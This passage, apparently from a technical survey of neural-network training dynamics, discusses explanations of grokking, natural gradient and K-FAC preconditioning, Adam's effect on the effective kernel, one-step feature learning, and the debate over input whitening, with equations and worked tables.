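If K is constant, the error in a mode with eigenvalue Λ settles at a fraction 2λ/(Λ + 2λ) of the target. With λ = 0.01, the fraction is 0.2% for Λ = 10 but 17% for Λ = 0.1. So the largest relative errors remain in the modes with the smallest eigenvalues, and these errors keep changing the kernel.

Pracher and colleagues simplified the later dynamics to a single mode and assumed that the remaining error in that mode strengthens the kernel there. They predicted a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate. In a ReLU network trained on addition modulo 97, periodic structure suited to the task grew stronger in the kernel between updates 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after training accuracy had leveled off. The delay also scaled as predicted in a grid of 7,560 networks trained on addition modulo 23.

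### Evidence against a complete explanation

The same delay can occur in models whose kernel never changes. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, can grok. For example, suppose the true predictor is (1,0), the only training input is (1,0), and training starts from β = (0,5) with λ = 0.001. The training error halves by t = 0.7. The second coefficient does not affect the training error, but it causes large errors on new inputs. Only weight decay reduces this coefficient, with a half-life of about 690. M is the identity throughout. A late change of kernel can cause grokking, but because grokking can also happen without one, a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) is not evidence of feature learning, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge.

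Other objections concern Kumar and colleagues' tests beyond their main example. In a transformer, they eliminated grokking by reducing the output factor α. They divided the learning rate by α² to keep training speed comparable, which is correct for squared loss and plain gradient descent, but the transformer used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient. Setting α = 0.5 therefore quadruples the step size and, in common implementations, the weight decay per step. When they held the learning rate constant, the trend reversed, and larger α led to earlier generalization. They also found that the features changed throughout training.

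Kunin and colleagues used the same α² correction in their grokking experiment, where they trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic with five output scales, five embedding scales and five random starts per setting. If their optimizer was adaptive, the results for output scale are open to the same objection. They also found that shrinking the initial embeddings, which hold less than 6% of the weights, greatly shortened the time to 99% test accuracy. This result is more distinctive and does not depend on the α² correction.

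Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, questioned whether there is a sudden transition. They measured how many random dimensions of the last hidden layer a linear rule needs to separate the classes. This number fell gradually in networks trained on modular addition, permutations and parity. Roughly 20–80% of the total decrease on training inputs, and 5–50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to improve. If the networks had learned no features before then, the number should have stayed flat. The gradual fall is strong evidence against an abrupt switch but weaker evidence against a slow change of kernel, which would also be gradual. The measure also covers only the last hidden layer.

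They also argue that a well-known example on handwritten digits, which Kumar and colleagues used as support, is an artifact. The example depends on initial weights more than four times their usual size and a training set of only 1,000 images. The hidden features first get worse, and final accuracy is only about 80%, while a standard support vector machine reaches nearly 98% on the task. With ordinary weights and the full training set, the delay disappears.

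### Why the derivation stops at two layers

The formula for Mₖ relies on each hidden neuron receiving the fixed inputs xᵢ. In a deeper network, neurons in the second hidden layer receive the outputs of the first, which change during training. When a first-layer neuron switches on, it changes the input of every neuron above it and may switch some of them on or off. Kunin and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to extending their theory.

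Deep linear networks avoid the problem because their layers multiply into a single predictor and gradient flow conserves the whole matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ. With ReLU neurons between the layers, gradient flow generally conserves only the diagonal entries, one balance per neuron, and these are not enough to recover M from the function.

Marcotte and colleagues' equation for the products of weights along paths covers deep ReLU networks, but it quickly becomes unwieldy. The network in the hierarchical experiment, for example, has 12,800 weights but about 134 million paths.

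## Natural gradient, K-FAC and Adam: how an optimizer reshapes the kernel's spectrum

The kernel K = J P Jᵀ can change through the optimizer's preconditioner P as well as the Jacobian J. Its eigenvalues set the decay rates of the error modes and often differ by factors of thousands. A suitable P can bring them closer together or even make them equal.

### Why natural gradient equalizes the error modes

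*Natural gradient descent* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's predictions rather than how far it moves the weights. For squared loss, it sets P to the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F = JᵀJ/n. The factor 1/n only rescales the learning rate, so we drop it and invert JᵀJ.

If the network has more weights than training examples, JᵀJ has no inverse. The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. Let K_GD = J Jᵀ be the kernel of plain gradient descent. If J has full row rank, meaning that no training example's gradient is a combination of the others, the pseudo-inverse is P = Jᵀ K_GD⁻² J, and the effective kernel is

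K = J P Jᵀ = K_GD K_GD⁻² K_GD = I.

The errors then follow dr/dt = −r. After one unit of time 37% of every mode remains, whatever the data or architecture.

This derivation does not assume that J is constant. As long as J keeps full row rank, the effective kernel on the training set stays the identity, even if K_GD changes completely. The kernel between a new input and the training inputs still depends on J, so feature learning can affect predictions without changing the effective kernel on the training set. A kernel distance of zero between effective kernels on the training set is therefore not evidence of lazy training here.

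With finite steps, J must also not change too quickly. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that two conditions are enough for convergence. J must have full row rank at the start, and within the region training can reach, it must change by at most C/3 times the square root of K_GD's smallest initial eigenvalue, for some C below ½. For step sizes η up to (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)², the squared error after k steps is at most (1 − η)ᵏ times its initial value. For example, if C = 0.1, η can be as large as 0.66. At infinite width C can be zero, and a single step with η = 1 fits the data.

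Zhang and colleagues showed that a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network meets both conditions with high probability when only its first layer is trained. The required width grows at least as fast as n⁴, where n is the number of training examples. For 100 examples, n⁴ is 100 million, so the proof covers no realistic network. In their test on handwritten fours and nines, however, 6,000 neurons per hidden layer were enough for the natural gradient step to move the outputs almost exactly along the negative gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs.

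### Block-diagonal and K-FAC approximations

The Fisher matrix of a network with p weights has p² entries, so practical methods approximate it. In *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*, Karakida and Osawa (2020) asked which approximations still make K a multiple of the identity in very wide networks.

The block-diagonal approximation ignores interactions between layers. Let Jₗ be the part of the Jacobian that belongs to layer l. The preconditioner for that layer is the pseudo-inverse of JₗᵀJₗ, so by the calculation above the layer contributes the identity to K, provided that Jₗ has full row rank. With N layers,

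K = Σₗ Jₗ (JₗᵀJₗ)⁺ Jₗᵀ = N I,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. Dividing the learning rate by N gives the same training curve as exact natural gradient.

Keeping more of the Fisher matrix does not always help. An approximation that also includes interactions between neighboring layers fails when the number of layers N leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, because the matrix that describes which layers interact is then singular. In Karakida and Osawa's experiments, a four-layer network trained as predicted once they made the damping small, while training of a five-layer network diverged.

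*K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies each layer's block further. The gradient of f(xᵢ) with respect to a layer's weight matrix is δᵢhᵢᵀ, where hᵢ is the layer's input and δᵢ is the signal that backpropagation sends to its output. K-FAC replaces the block with a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, A = Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ and B = Σᵢ δᵢδᵢᵀ. Up to scale, the layer's contribution to K is then

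(hᵢᵀ A⁺ hⱼ)(δᵢᵀ B⁺ δⱼ).

If the vectors hᵢ are linearly independent, the first factor is 1 for i = j and 0 otherwise, which makes the contribution diagonal. The second factor does the same if the δᵢ are linearly independent. In wide networks, the hidden layers' contributions are normally diagonal.

The first layer can be an exception, because the inputs cannot be linearly independent when there are more training examples than input coordinates. The layer then contributes a diagonal matrix with entries xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, which lie between 0 and 1. The entry is small for an input that resembles many others and large for an unusual one. In the two-layer network that Zhang and colleagues studied, this matrix is the whole kernel, so each training error decays independently but at its own rate. Their convergence bound therefore depends on the condition number of XᵀX.

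In deeper networks the problem is much milder. For networks with N layers, one output and no biases, Karakida and Osawa found that each of the other N − 1 layers contributes the identity to K, so every eigenvalue of K lies between N − 1 and N. With three layers, the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of at most 1.5. A known transformation of the inputs makes XᵀX proportional to the identity while keeping every input at length 1, which removes this difference.

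The blocks can be as small as a single neuron's weights, under an independence assumption on the backpropagated signals. Diagonal preconditioners, which scale each weight separately, did not equalize the modes in Karakida and Osawa's experiments. They gave K a better condition number than plain gradient descent did, but the condition number stayed above 1 even in wide networks. Adam also scales each weight separately, so it should not be expected to equalize them either.

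### Damping and the smallest eigenvalues

Inverting very small eigenvalues is numerically risky. The *Levenberg–Marquardt* method, also called damped Gauss-Newton, adds a constant μ to every eigenvalue of JᵀJ before inverting, so P = (JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹. A singular value s of J corresponds to an eigenvalue λ = s² of K_GD. Multiplying by Jᵀ, P and J gives s · 1/(s² + μ) · s, so the mode's new rate is

λ/(λ + μ).

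The table applies this formula to a kernel with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01.

| Optimizer | λ = 100 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 | Fastest to slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 to 1 |
| μ = 100 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 5,000 to 1 |
| μ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 100 to 1 |
| μ = 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 |
| μ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Modes with eigenvalue λ well above the damping μ all decay at nearly the same rate, close to 1. Modes with λ well below μ decay at a rate of about λ/μ, so their rates remain as uneven as under gradient descent.

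The smaller spread also allows larger steps. With η = 0.01, gradient descent needs about 6,900 steps to halve the error in the slowest mode. With μ = 1 and η = 1, the damped method needs about 70, although each step takes more computation because it requires solving a large linear system.

Undamped Gauss-Newton usually discards eigenvalues below some cutoff, so modes above the cutoff decay at rate 1 and modes below it do not decay.

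### When a fixed P changes the final function

Suppose that J is constant and training reaches zero error. The equation dθ/dt = −P Jᵀ r moves the weights only along combinations of the columns of P Jᵀ. If K is invertible, only one such movement fits the labels:

θ_final − θ₀ = P Jᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀),

where f₀ is the vector of initial outputs. For a positive definite P, this is the fit with the smallest value of ΔᵀP⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the total change in the weights. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, used this formula for linear regression, where Δ is the vector of coefficients if training starts from zero.

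A general P therefore changes the final function. An important exception is a P that only recombines the training gradients, so that P Jᵀ = Jᵀ S for some invertible n × n matrix S. In that case K = K_GD S, and

θ_final − θ₀ = Jᵀ S (K_GD S)⁻¹ (y − f₀) = Jᵀ K_GD⁻¹ (y − f₀).

S cancels, leaving the same solution as plain gradient descent. Exact natural gradient belongs to this class, and the damped method does too because (JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹Jᵀ = Jᵀ(J Jᵀ + μI)⁻¹.

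| Fixed preconditioner | Form of P Jᵀ | Final function |
|---|---|---|
| Exact natural gradient | Jᵀ K_GD⁻¹ | same as gradient descent |
| Levenberg–Marquardt | Jᵀ (K_GD + μI)⁻¹ | same |
| Fisher matrix of the whole population | generally not Jᵀ S | generally different |
| Block-diagonal or K-FAC | generally not Jᵀ S | generally different |
| Separate scale for each weight | generally not Jᵀ S | generally different |

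In the first section's example with the single input (1,1), gradient descent ended at (0.5, 0.5), and gradient descent preconditioned by P = diag(4,1) ended at (0.8, 0.2). Levenberg–Marquardt also gives (0.5, 0.5), because (XᵀX + μI)⁻¹ only rescales the vector (1,1). But if the first input coordinate has variance ¼ across the population and the second has variance 1, the inverse of the population Fisher matrix is diag(4,1), so natural gradient with that Fisher matrix ends at (0.8, 0.2). This solution has a larger norm than (0.5, 0.5), but its average squared output over the population is 0.20, compared with 0.31 for (0.5, 0.5).

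Which solution predicts better depends on the task. Amari and colleagues calculated the test error for random data with more coefficients (d) than examples (n). Preconditioning with the population Fisher matrix reduces the error due to noisy labels to its minimum, σ²/(d/n − 1), where σ² is the noise variance. This preconditioning also helps when the target depends mainly on input directions with low variance. Gradient descent predicts better when the labels are clean and the target is spread evenly over the coefficients. Networks trained to imitate other networks followed the same trends.

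The block-diagonal and K-FAC solutions also differ from each other. When the outputs start at zero, a network trained with the block-diagonal approximation predicts the average of kernel regressions, one for each layer's kernel. The approximations still reached similar test accuracies in Karakida and Osawa's tests on digits and CIFAR-10.

Even optimizers that would converge to the same function give different functions if training stops early. Natural gradient learns the modes that gradient descent learns slowly as quickly as the rest, so early stopping no longer filters out the noise in them.

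### Modifying the spectrum through the errors

Geifmann, Barzilai and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Inductive Bias of Wide Neural Networks*, proposed choosing S directly. Their method multiplies the errors by S before backpropagation:

θ_new = θ − η Jᵀ S r.

This update is gradient descent on the modified loss ½rᵀSr. S has n² entries, far fewer than the p² of a general P when the network has many more weights than examples. Because the update has the form JᵀS, it still moves the weights only along combinations of the training gradients. If S is positive definite, the modified loss is also zero exactly when the ordinary loss is zero, so the preconditioner leaves the final test predictions of a very wide network unchanged.

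Geifman and colleagues give S the same eigenvectors as the kernel and choose eigenvalues for S that produce the desired rates. With kernel eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, for example, S can reduce the first rate to 1 and leave the others unchanged. This raises the largest stable step size from 0.02 to 2, although no mode speeds up at a fixed step size. They calculate S once at the start and prove that the resulting linear prediction for the errors becomes accurate as the width grows.

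In a test on points around a circle with target sin(kθ), ordinary training needed a number of iterations roughly proportional to k². With S equal to the inverse kernel, the method needed nearly the same number for each k tested.

They also suggest that changing the spectrum can reduce overfitting, but their supporting experiment uses kernel regression with a kernel that is modified for the test inputs too. Their theorem implies that multiplying the training errors by S does not reduce overfitting at convergence. S does affect the final function if training includes a penalty γ on the weights. The predictions then use (K_GD + γS⁻¹)⁻¹y instead of K_GD⁻¹y, so the penalty shrinks modes less if S speeds them up.

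### Preconditioning and delayed generalization

In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues tested the formula λ/(λ + μ) by training a network with 80 hidden neurons to fit a sum of three sine waves at 100 points. With Gauss-Newton, the first ten Fourier components of the error decayed at nearly the same exponential rate. Levenberg–Marquardt fell between Gauss-Newton and gradient descent, and approached Gauss-Newton as μ shrank. The advantage over gradient descent faded once the network left the lazy regime. They then used the formula to study grokking.

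They also trained networks to solve the Poisson equation with low-, medium- and high-frequency solutions. Gradient descent and Adam reduced the loss faster than Levenberg–Marquardt at first, probably by removing the low-frequency errors. Levenberg–Marquardt did better relative to them as the frequency rose, and its loss fell at a similar rate for all three solutions.

Jiang and colleagues repeated several grokking experiments in which a large output factor or large initial weights delay generalization. Levenberg–Marquardt greatly shortened the delay on modular addition and on Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task, and made it nearly independent of the output factor. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks grok because they spend a long time in the lazy regime, where gradient descent learns the slow modes last.

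Shorter delays are good evidence that slow modes contribute to grokking, but weaker evidence that the kernel changes later. If the initial kernel can already solve the task through its slow modes, speeding up those modes removes the delay without any feature learning. Otherwise, the kernel must still change, because faster fitting alone does not help. Measuring the kernel could distinguish these cases, but the argument relies mainly on loss and accuracy curves.

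Faster generalization came with lower final accuracy. A transformer trained on modular arithmetic with a version of Gauss-Newton reached about 45% validation accuracy, compared with 100% for Adam. On handwritten digits, Levenberg–Marquardt also ended below Adam and AdamW. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to curvature-based methods keeping the network close to the lazy regime. Switching to AdamW after 2,000 iterations restored the accuracy, and they recommend such a switch once the lazy phase is over.

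This explanation is plausible, since with a fixed kernel and squared loss Levenberg–Marquardt would end at the same function as gradient descent. But the comparison was with Adam and AdamW, which can select a different solution even when J is constant, and AdamW also applies weight decay. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of P rather than from feature learning. A comparison with plain gradient descent, run to the same training loss, would be more informative.

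### Why Adam has no fixed linear kernel

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Its preconditioner depends on the whole history of gradients, and so on the past errors. Early in training with a small learning rate, the gradients in both averages come from nearly the same weights. Each step then approximately follows the sign of the gradient, a method called *sign descent*:

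dr/dt = −J sign(Jᵀ r).

We can still write this as −J P Jᵀ r, with 1/|gⱼ| as the entry of P for a weight with gradient gⱼ. But P now depends on the current errors, so the effective kernel changes even if J is constant. For linear regression on the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), errors of 1 and 0.1 both fall at speed 1 and reach zero at t = 1 and t = 0.1. Under a fixed kernel, they would decay exponentially, with half-lives that do not depend on their size.

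Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that a kernel is still possible if each step uses only one training example. The gradient is then rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), and its sign splits into sign(rᵢ) times sign(∇f(xᵢ)). If J stays constant, each step changes the output at x by

−η sign(rᵢ) · ∇f(x)ᵀ sign(∇f(xᵢ)).

The last factor is a fixed kernel, though it is not symmetric in x and xᵢ. The sign of the error replaces the error itself, so the dynamics are still not linear.

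With larger batches, the sign of the summed gradient is generally not the sum of the per-example signs. For example, suppose a linear model has inputs (1,1) and (1,−1) with errors 1 and 0.5. A sign step on the first example alone would change the two outputs by −(2,0)η, and a step on the second alone would change them by −(0,2)η. The batch gradient is (1.5, 0.5), whose sign is (1,1), so the joint step changes the outputs by −(2,0)η. The error on the second input stays at 0.5, and no kernel that adds up separate contributions from the two examples can reproduce this.

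Malladi and colleagues tested their kernel by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They used prompts to turn each task into filling in a missing word. They also tested a symmetric version of the kernel, which takes the sign of both gradients, because regression is harder to solve with the asymmetric version. The table gives test accuracies with 64 examples per class for one task where the kernels worked well and one where they did not.

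| Method | Movie-review sentiment (SST-2) | Question type (TREC) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with Adam | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Asymmetric sign kernel | 88.9% | 21.0% |
| Symmetric sign kernel | 89.1% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary NTK | 89.2% | 77.8% |

Across the tasks, the ordinary NTK did about as well as the symmetric sign kernel. These accuracies therefore support the idea that prompted fine-tuning can be close to lazy, but provide little evidence for the sign formula. The direct test of laziness was also lenient, because it counted the features as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2, which allows entries to change by more than their initial size.

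For general batches, a nonlinear equation replaces the kernel. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, studied optimizers that process each weight's gradients separately, including Adam, in infinitely wide networks. Let Q be the rule that turns gradients into updates. In the lazy limit J is constant, so in simplified form the outputs follow

df/dt = −J Q(Jᵀ r).

The right side depends only on the errors, or on their history if the optimizer has memory, so the outputs still follow a closed equation. That equation is linear only if Q is linear.

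Yang and Littwin proved that, at infinite width and over a fixed training time, the scaling of the weights and learning rates determines whether a network trained with an adaptive optimizer learns features, as it does for gradient descent. The optimizer does not escape the lazy regime by raising its own effective learning rate. With Adam, a change in the effective kernel J P Jᵀ is therefore not evidence of feature learning, because P can change while J stays fixed. K_GD = J Jᵀ is a better measure of whether the features have changed.

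### The optimizer's effect on internal activity

The same algebra applies to a network's internal activity. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Empirical NTK*, collected all of a network's internal variables, for every input and time step, into one vector h. Let D contain the immediate effects of the weights on these variables, and let R describe how a change in one variable spreads to the others. (Their notation uses P and K for different matrices.) If e is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, a small step with preconditioner P changes the internal activity by

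Δh = −η R (D P Dᵀ) Rᵀ e.

Within one step, the optimizer affects only the middle factor. For plain gradient descent, this factor is D Dᵀ. In networks built from weight matrices, it depends only on the inner products of the vectors that the weights multiply, which in a recurrent network are the inputs and hidden states. An error signal therefore causes learning only if, after backpropagation, it overlaps with the network's current activity. Hazelden and colleagues call this restriction self-referential bias.

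A preconditioner P can amplify a small overlap, but if the overlap is zero (Dᵀ Rᵀ e = 0), then Δh = 0 for every P.

Hazelden and colleagues demonstrated this with a recurrent network trained to reproduce a stimulus after a delay. With a standard initialization, the network's hidden activity died out before the response was due, and stochastic gradient descent learned only one of the target's three main patterns before stalling. With an initialization that sustained this activity, gradient descent learned all three. Shampoo, an optimizer that preconditions whole weight matrices, escaped the plateau after about 750 iterations, even with the standard initialization.

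The formula describes a single step, and Hazelden and colleagues caution that optimizers with memory may not reduce to a fixed P. In the Shampoo run, the kernel of plain gradient descent, which leaves out the preconditioner, became more aligned with the missing patterns before they were clearly visible in the hidden activity. So the preconditioner had changed the network's Jacobian as well as the speed of learning.

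## How preconditioning changes which features are learned

The optimizer preconditioner P changes the effective kernel K = J P Jᵀ immediately. It also influences the weights at later steps, which determine the Jacobian J and therefore the features the network can use. This delayed effect is easiest to isolate in a single large gradient step on the first layer.

### One large step on the first layer

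Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyzed such a step in a two-layer network with h neurons,

f(x) = (1/√h) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼᵀx),

where the output weights aⱼ start with size about 1/√h, as in mean-field scaling. The inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all d directions. The labels come from a *single-index model*, y = g(uᵀx) plus noise, so they depend on the input only through its component along an unknown unit vector u. After one gradient step on the first layer, Ba and colleagues froze that layer and fitted the output weights to fresh data by ridge regression. They let the number of examples n, the dimension d and the width h grow in proportion.

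The initial outputs are close to zero, so the errors are approximately minus the labels. With a suitably scaled step size η, neuron j moves by

Δwⱼ = η aⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(wⱼᵀxᵢ) xᵢ.

The slopes σ′ differ between examples, but for random weights they are almost unrelated to the labels. Replacing them by their average μ gives

Δwⱼ ≈ η μ aⱼ v, with v = Xᵀy/n.

All neurons move along the same vector v, each by its own amount, so the change in the weight matrix is nearly rank one. The rank-one approximation has relative error at most of order log²n/√n. If g has a linear part, v approaches a multiple of u as n/d grows.

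The step changes how the network compares inputs. Ridge regression on the hidden features uses the kernel (1/h) Σⱼ σ(wⱼᵀx) σ(wⱼᵀx′), which is the output layer's part of the NTK. In a wide network this kernel depends on the inputs only through the variances and covariance of wⱼᵀx and wⱼᵀx′. Before the step, the covariance is xᵀx′/d. Afterwards it is approximately

xᵀ(I/d + c v vᵀ)x′, with c = η²μ²/h.

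If η is of order 1, c is tiny. Ba and colleagues proved that the new features still predict better than the initial ones, but no better than the best linear function of the inputs. If η is of order √h, c stays of order 1. For example, with d = 500 and c‖v‖² = 1, the weight on direction v rises from 0.002 to about 1, while the weight on every perpendicular direction stays at 0.002.

This makes some new targets learnable. In the same regime, ridge regression with the initial features, the initial NTK or any smooth kernel that depends only on inner products or distances cannot learn the nonlinear part of the target. For example, if g is the error function erf, its mean square is 0.465, of which 0.040 is nonlinear, so the error of all these kernels stays at or above 0.040 however large n/d is. After one large step in a network with erf activations, the error instead falls in proportion to d/n.

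The reason is that neuron j now computes approximately erf(κⱼ uᵀx + ξⱼ), where κⱼ depends on aⱼ and ξⱼ is a random contribution from the initial weights. Averaging erf(κz + ξ) over ξ gives erf(κz/√3), which equals the target when κ = √3. Some neurons have a κⱼ close to this value, and ridge regression can combine them.

The erf example is favorable because the activation matches the target. Ba and colleagues also proved an advantage over fixed kernels for a tanh network with a tanh target, but they caution that most targets need more than one step. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to a second step. After the first step, at most one singular value of the weight matrix lies outside the random bulk. Depending on the step size, the second step can add more such singular values, each corresponding to a newly learned direction.

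### Inputs that vary more in some directions

The vector v points toward u only because the inputs vary equally in all directions. If the inputs have covariance Σ, v approaches a multiple of Σu instead. Suppose the target depends equally on 100 independent inputs, one with variance 100 and the rest with variance 1. The cosine between Σu and u is then 0.20, an angle of 79 degrees. More data cannot correct this error, because the expected gradient already contains it.

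Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, calculated the cosine for a random target direction in the same proportional limit. When n is much larger than d, it is

(Tr Σ/d) / √(Tr Σ²/d),

which equals 1 only if Σ is a multiple of the identity. Their remedy is to multiply each neuron's gradient by (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, where Σ̂ is the covariance of the training inputs and λ is a small damping constant. The neurons then move along

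(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy/n,

which is the ridge regression estimate of the target's linear part. Zhang and colleagues proved that its cosine with u approaches 1 as λ and d/n go to zero. This preconditioner is the input factor of K-FAC.

In a simulation with 200 inputs and 6,000 examples, half the inputs had variance 1 + ε and the other half 1 − ε. The finite-n formula predicts that the cosine for plain gradient descent falls from 0.95 at ε = 0 to 0.69 as ε approaches 1. The simulated cosines matched this decline, while the K-FAC direction remained accurate.

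The same problem arises over many steps when a network learns features for later tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered a linear network W₂W₁x trained on labels W₂\*W₁\*x plus noise, where W₁\* reduces the input to k features. Without noise, the gradient for the first layer is

W₂ᵀ(W₂W₁ − W₂\*W₁\*)Σ̂.

The factor Σ̂ on the right pulls W₁ toward directions outside the target's feature space. The factor W₂ᵀ on the left makes some features much slower to learn than others. K-FAC multiplies the gradient by (W₂ᵀW₂)⁻¹ on the left and Σ̂⁻¹ on the right, which leaves

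W₁ − (W₂ᵀW₂)⁻¹W₂ᵀW₂\*W₁\*.

A step against this matrix moves W₁ straight toward a matrix whose rows lie in the target's feature space.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that on some problems, even with unlimited data and inputs that vary equally in all directions, plain gradient descent with a fixed step size multiplies the distance to the right feature space by at least 1 − 4/r per step. Here r is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of W₂\*ᵀW₂\*. For r = 100, a tenfold reduction takes more than 56 steps. With K-FAC the factor is at most 1 − 0.9η plus a noise term, so four steps suffice at η = 0.5 when the noise is negligible. However, the K-FAC theorem applies only when training starts close to the right feature space.

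In a test problem with 100 inputs, eight features and 15 outputs, several optimizers reduced the training loss while barely approaching the right feature space. K-FAC came closest to that space and had the lowest error on a new task that shared the features but had a different input covariance. Adam helped only slightly, and full natural gradient did much worse than its K-FAC approximation.

With batch normalization, which rescales activations using their current statistics, the training loss converged but the features did not. Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing batch normalization to whitening, which gives the inputs equal variance in all directions. A network trained on whitened inputs learns the rows of W₁\*Σ^(1/2) instead of W₁\*. If a new task's inputs have a different covariance and the network whitens them again, these features no longer fit. A preconditioner speeds up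 training in a similar way but keeps the weights in the original coordinates.

### Powers of the input covariance

Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, asked how the choice of preconditioner affects features in general. Let Z = XW be the inputs to the first layer's neurons, with one row per training example, and let D be the gradient of the loss with respect to Z. If each neuron's gradient is multiplied by the same d × d matrix P, one step gives

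Z_new = Z − η(X P Xᵀ)D.

The training inputs enter this update only through X P Xᵀ, whose entries xᵢᵀPxⱼ measure how similar two inputs are. The later layers receive the inputs only through Z. Yoshida and Nitanda proved that the training state then contains no information about the inputs beyond the labels and the similarity matrices from all steps so far. Predictions on a new input also depend on its similarity to each training input.

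The theorem requires that the random distribution of the initial weights match P and that the first-layer P depend only on the inputs. Standard initializations generally violate the first condition. Adam violates the second because its preconditioner depends on the errors.

Yoshida and Nitanda then set P = Σᵖ, where p is now an exponent and not the number of weights. If Σ has eigenvalues λⱼ, the similarity matrix weights the direction of the jth eigenvector of Σ by λⱼᵖ⁺¹. Gradient descent is the case p = 0. At p = −1 all directions receive equal weight, and values of p below −1 favor the low-variance directions.

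To isolate the effect on a learned feature, they trained a single ReLU neuron on a target that depends equally on all directions once each is rescaled to unit variance. Let qⱼ be the neuron's coefficient for rescaled direction j. The expected loss depends only on the length of q, so no direction fits better than another. Gradient flow gives

dqⱼ/dt = λⱼᵖ⁺¹ s(t) qⱼ,

where the factor s(t) is the same for all j and reaches zero when ‖q‖ = √(2/π), about 0.80. The next table solves this equation for eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, starting from q = (0.01, 0.01). The last column gives the first direction's share of ‖q‖², which measures how much of the neuron's sensitivity lies along it.

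| p | Weights λᵖ⁺¹ | Final share of the high-variance direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 0.1 | 99.98% |
| −0.5 | 3.2 and 0.32 | 99.96% |
| −1 | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| −2 | 0.1 and 10 | 0.02% |

For p = 0, the first coefficient grows eightyfold while the second grows by 4.5%. For p = −1, both grow to 0.56. The expected loss ends at 1.84 in every case, so the differences in what the neurons learned can't be detected from it. Yoshida and Nitanda proved that a larger p always shifts sensitivity toward the higher-variance directions, even when they compared neurons at the same loss earlier in training. The result is exact but narrow. A neuron with zero output would have a loss of 2, so the trained neuron explains little of this target.

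### Label noise, distribution shift and transfer

Whether a shift in sensitivity helps depends on where the useful signal lies. Yoshida and Nitanda tested this with two-layer ReLU networks of 256 hidden neurons.

The label-noise experiments used 200 examples with ten inputs. In the first version, the input carrying the signal had variance 10 and the other nine had variance 0.1. The second version swapped these variances. Test error was lower with p closer to 0 in the first version and closer to −2 in the second, and the differences grew with the noise. Powers of an approximate diagonal Hessian gave the same pattern as powers of the exact covariance, except in one setting where training diverged.

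The distribution-shift test used handwritten digits with a faint noise pattern specific to each class. Both the digit and the pattern predicted the label during training, but only one did at test time. All optimizers had near-perfect accuracy on ordinary validation images. Gradient descent did better than second-order methods such as K-FAC when the digit still predicted the label, and worse when the noise pattern did. Adam behaved more like gradient descent than K-FAC did. Yoshida and Nitanda treat Adam as roughly p = −0.5, a value that also gives almost the same result as p = 0 in the single-neuron example.

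In the transfer test, Yoshida and Nitanda first trained the networks on a task with its signal in a high- or low-variance direction. They then froze the first layer and refitted the output layer to a second task with its signal at the opposite extreme. The exponent p = −1 gave the lowest error on the second task in both cases, even though it was usually not the best for the first. This supports treating all directions equally when the later task is unknown. But the test always moved the signal to the opposite extreme, which makes a strong preference for either end risky, whereas related tasks in practice may share their high-variance features.

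### The dispute over whitening

The choice p = −1 has the same effect on the similarity matrix as whitening the inputs. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) argued that whitening can harm generalization or prevent it. They proved that under plain gradient descent, with a fully connected first layer and initial weights that favor no direction, predictions depend on the inputs only through their inner products. Yoshida and Nitanda later extended this theorem.

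Whitening removes some or all of the information in these inner products. If there are no more inputs than dimensions, and the whitening uses the test inputs as well as the training inputs, every inner product between two different inputs becomes zero. The inner products then carry no information about which training examples a test input resembles, so the network's test predictions are no better than chance. With more inputs than dimensions, whitening removes d(d+1)/2 of the independent numbers in the inner products, where d is the input dimension. This is the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix. For d = 100, whitening removes about 83% of the independent numbers with 110 inputs and 5% with 1,000 inputs.

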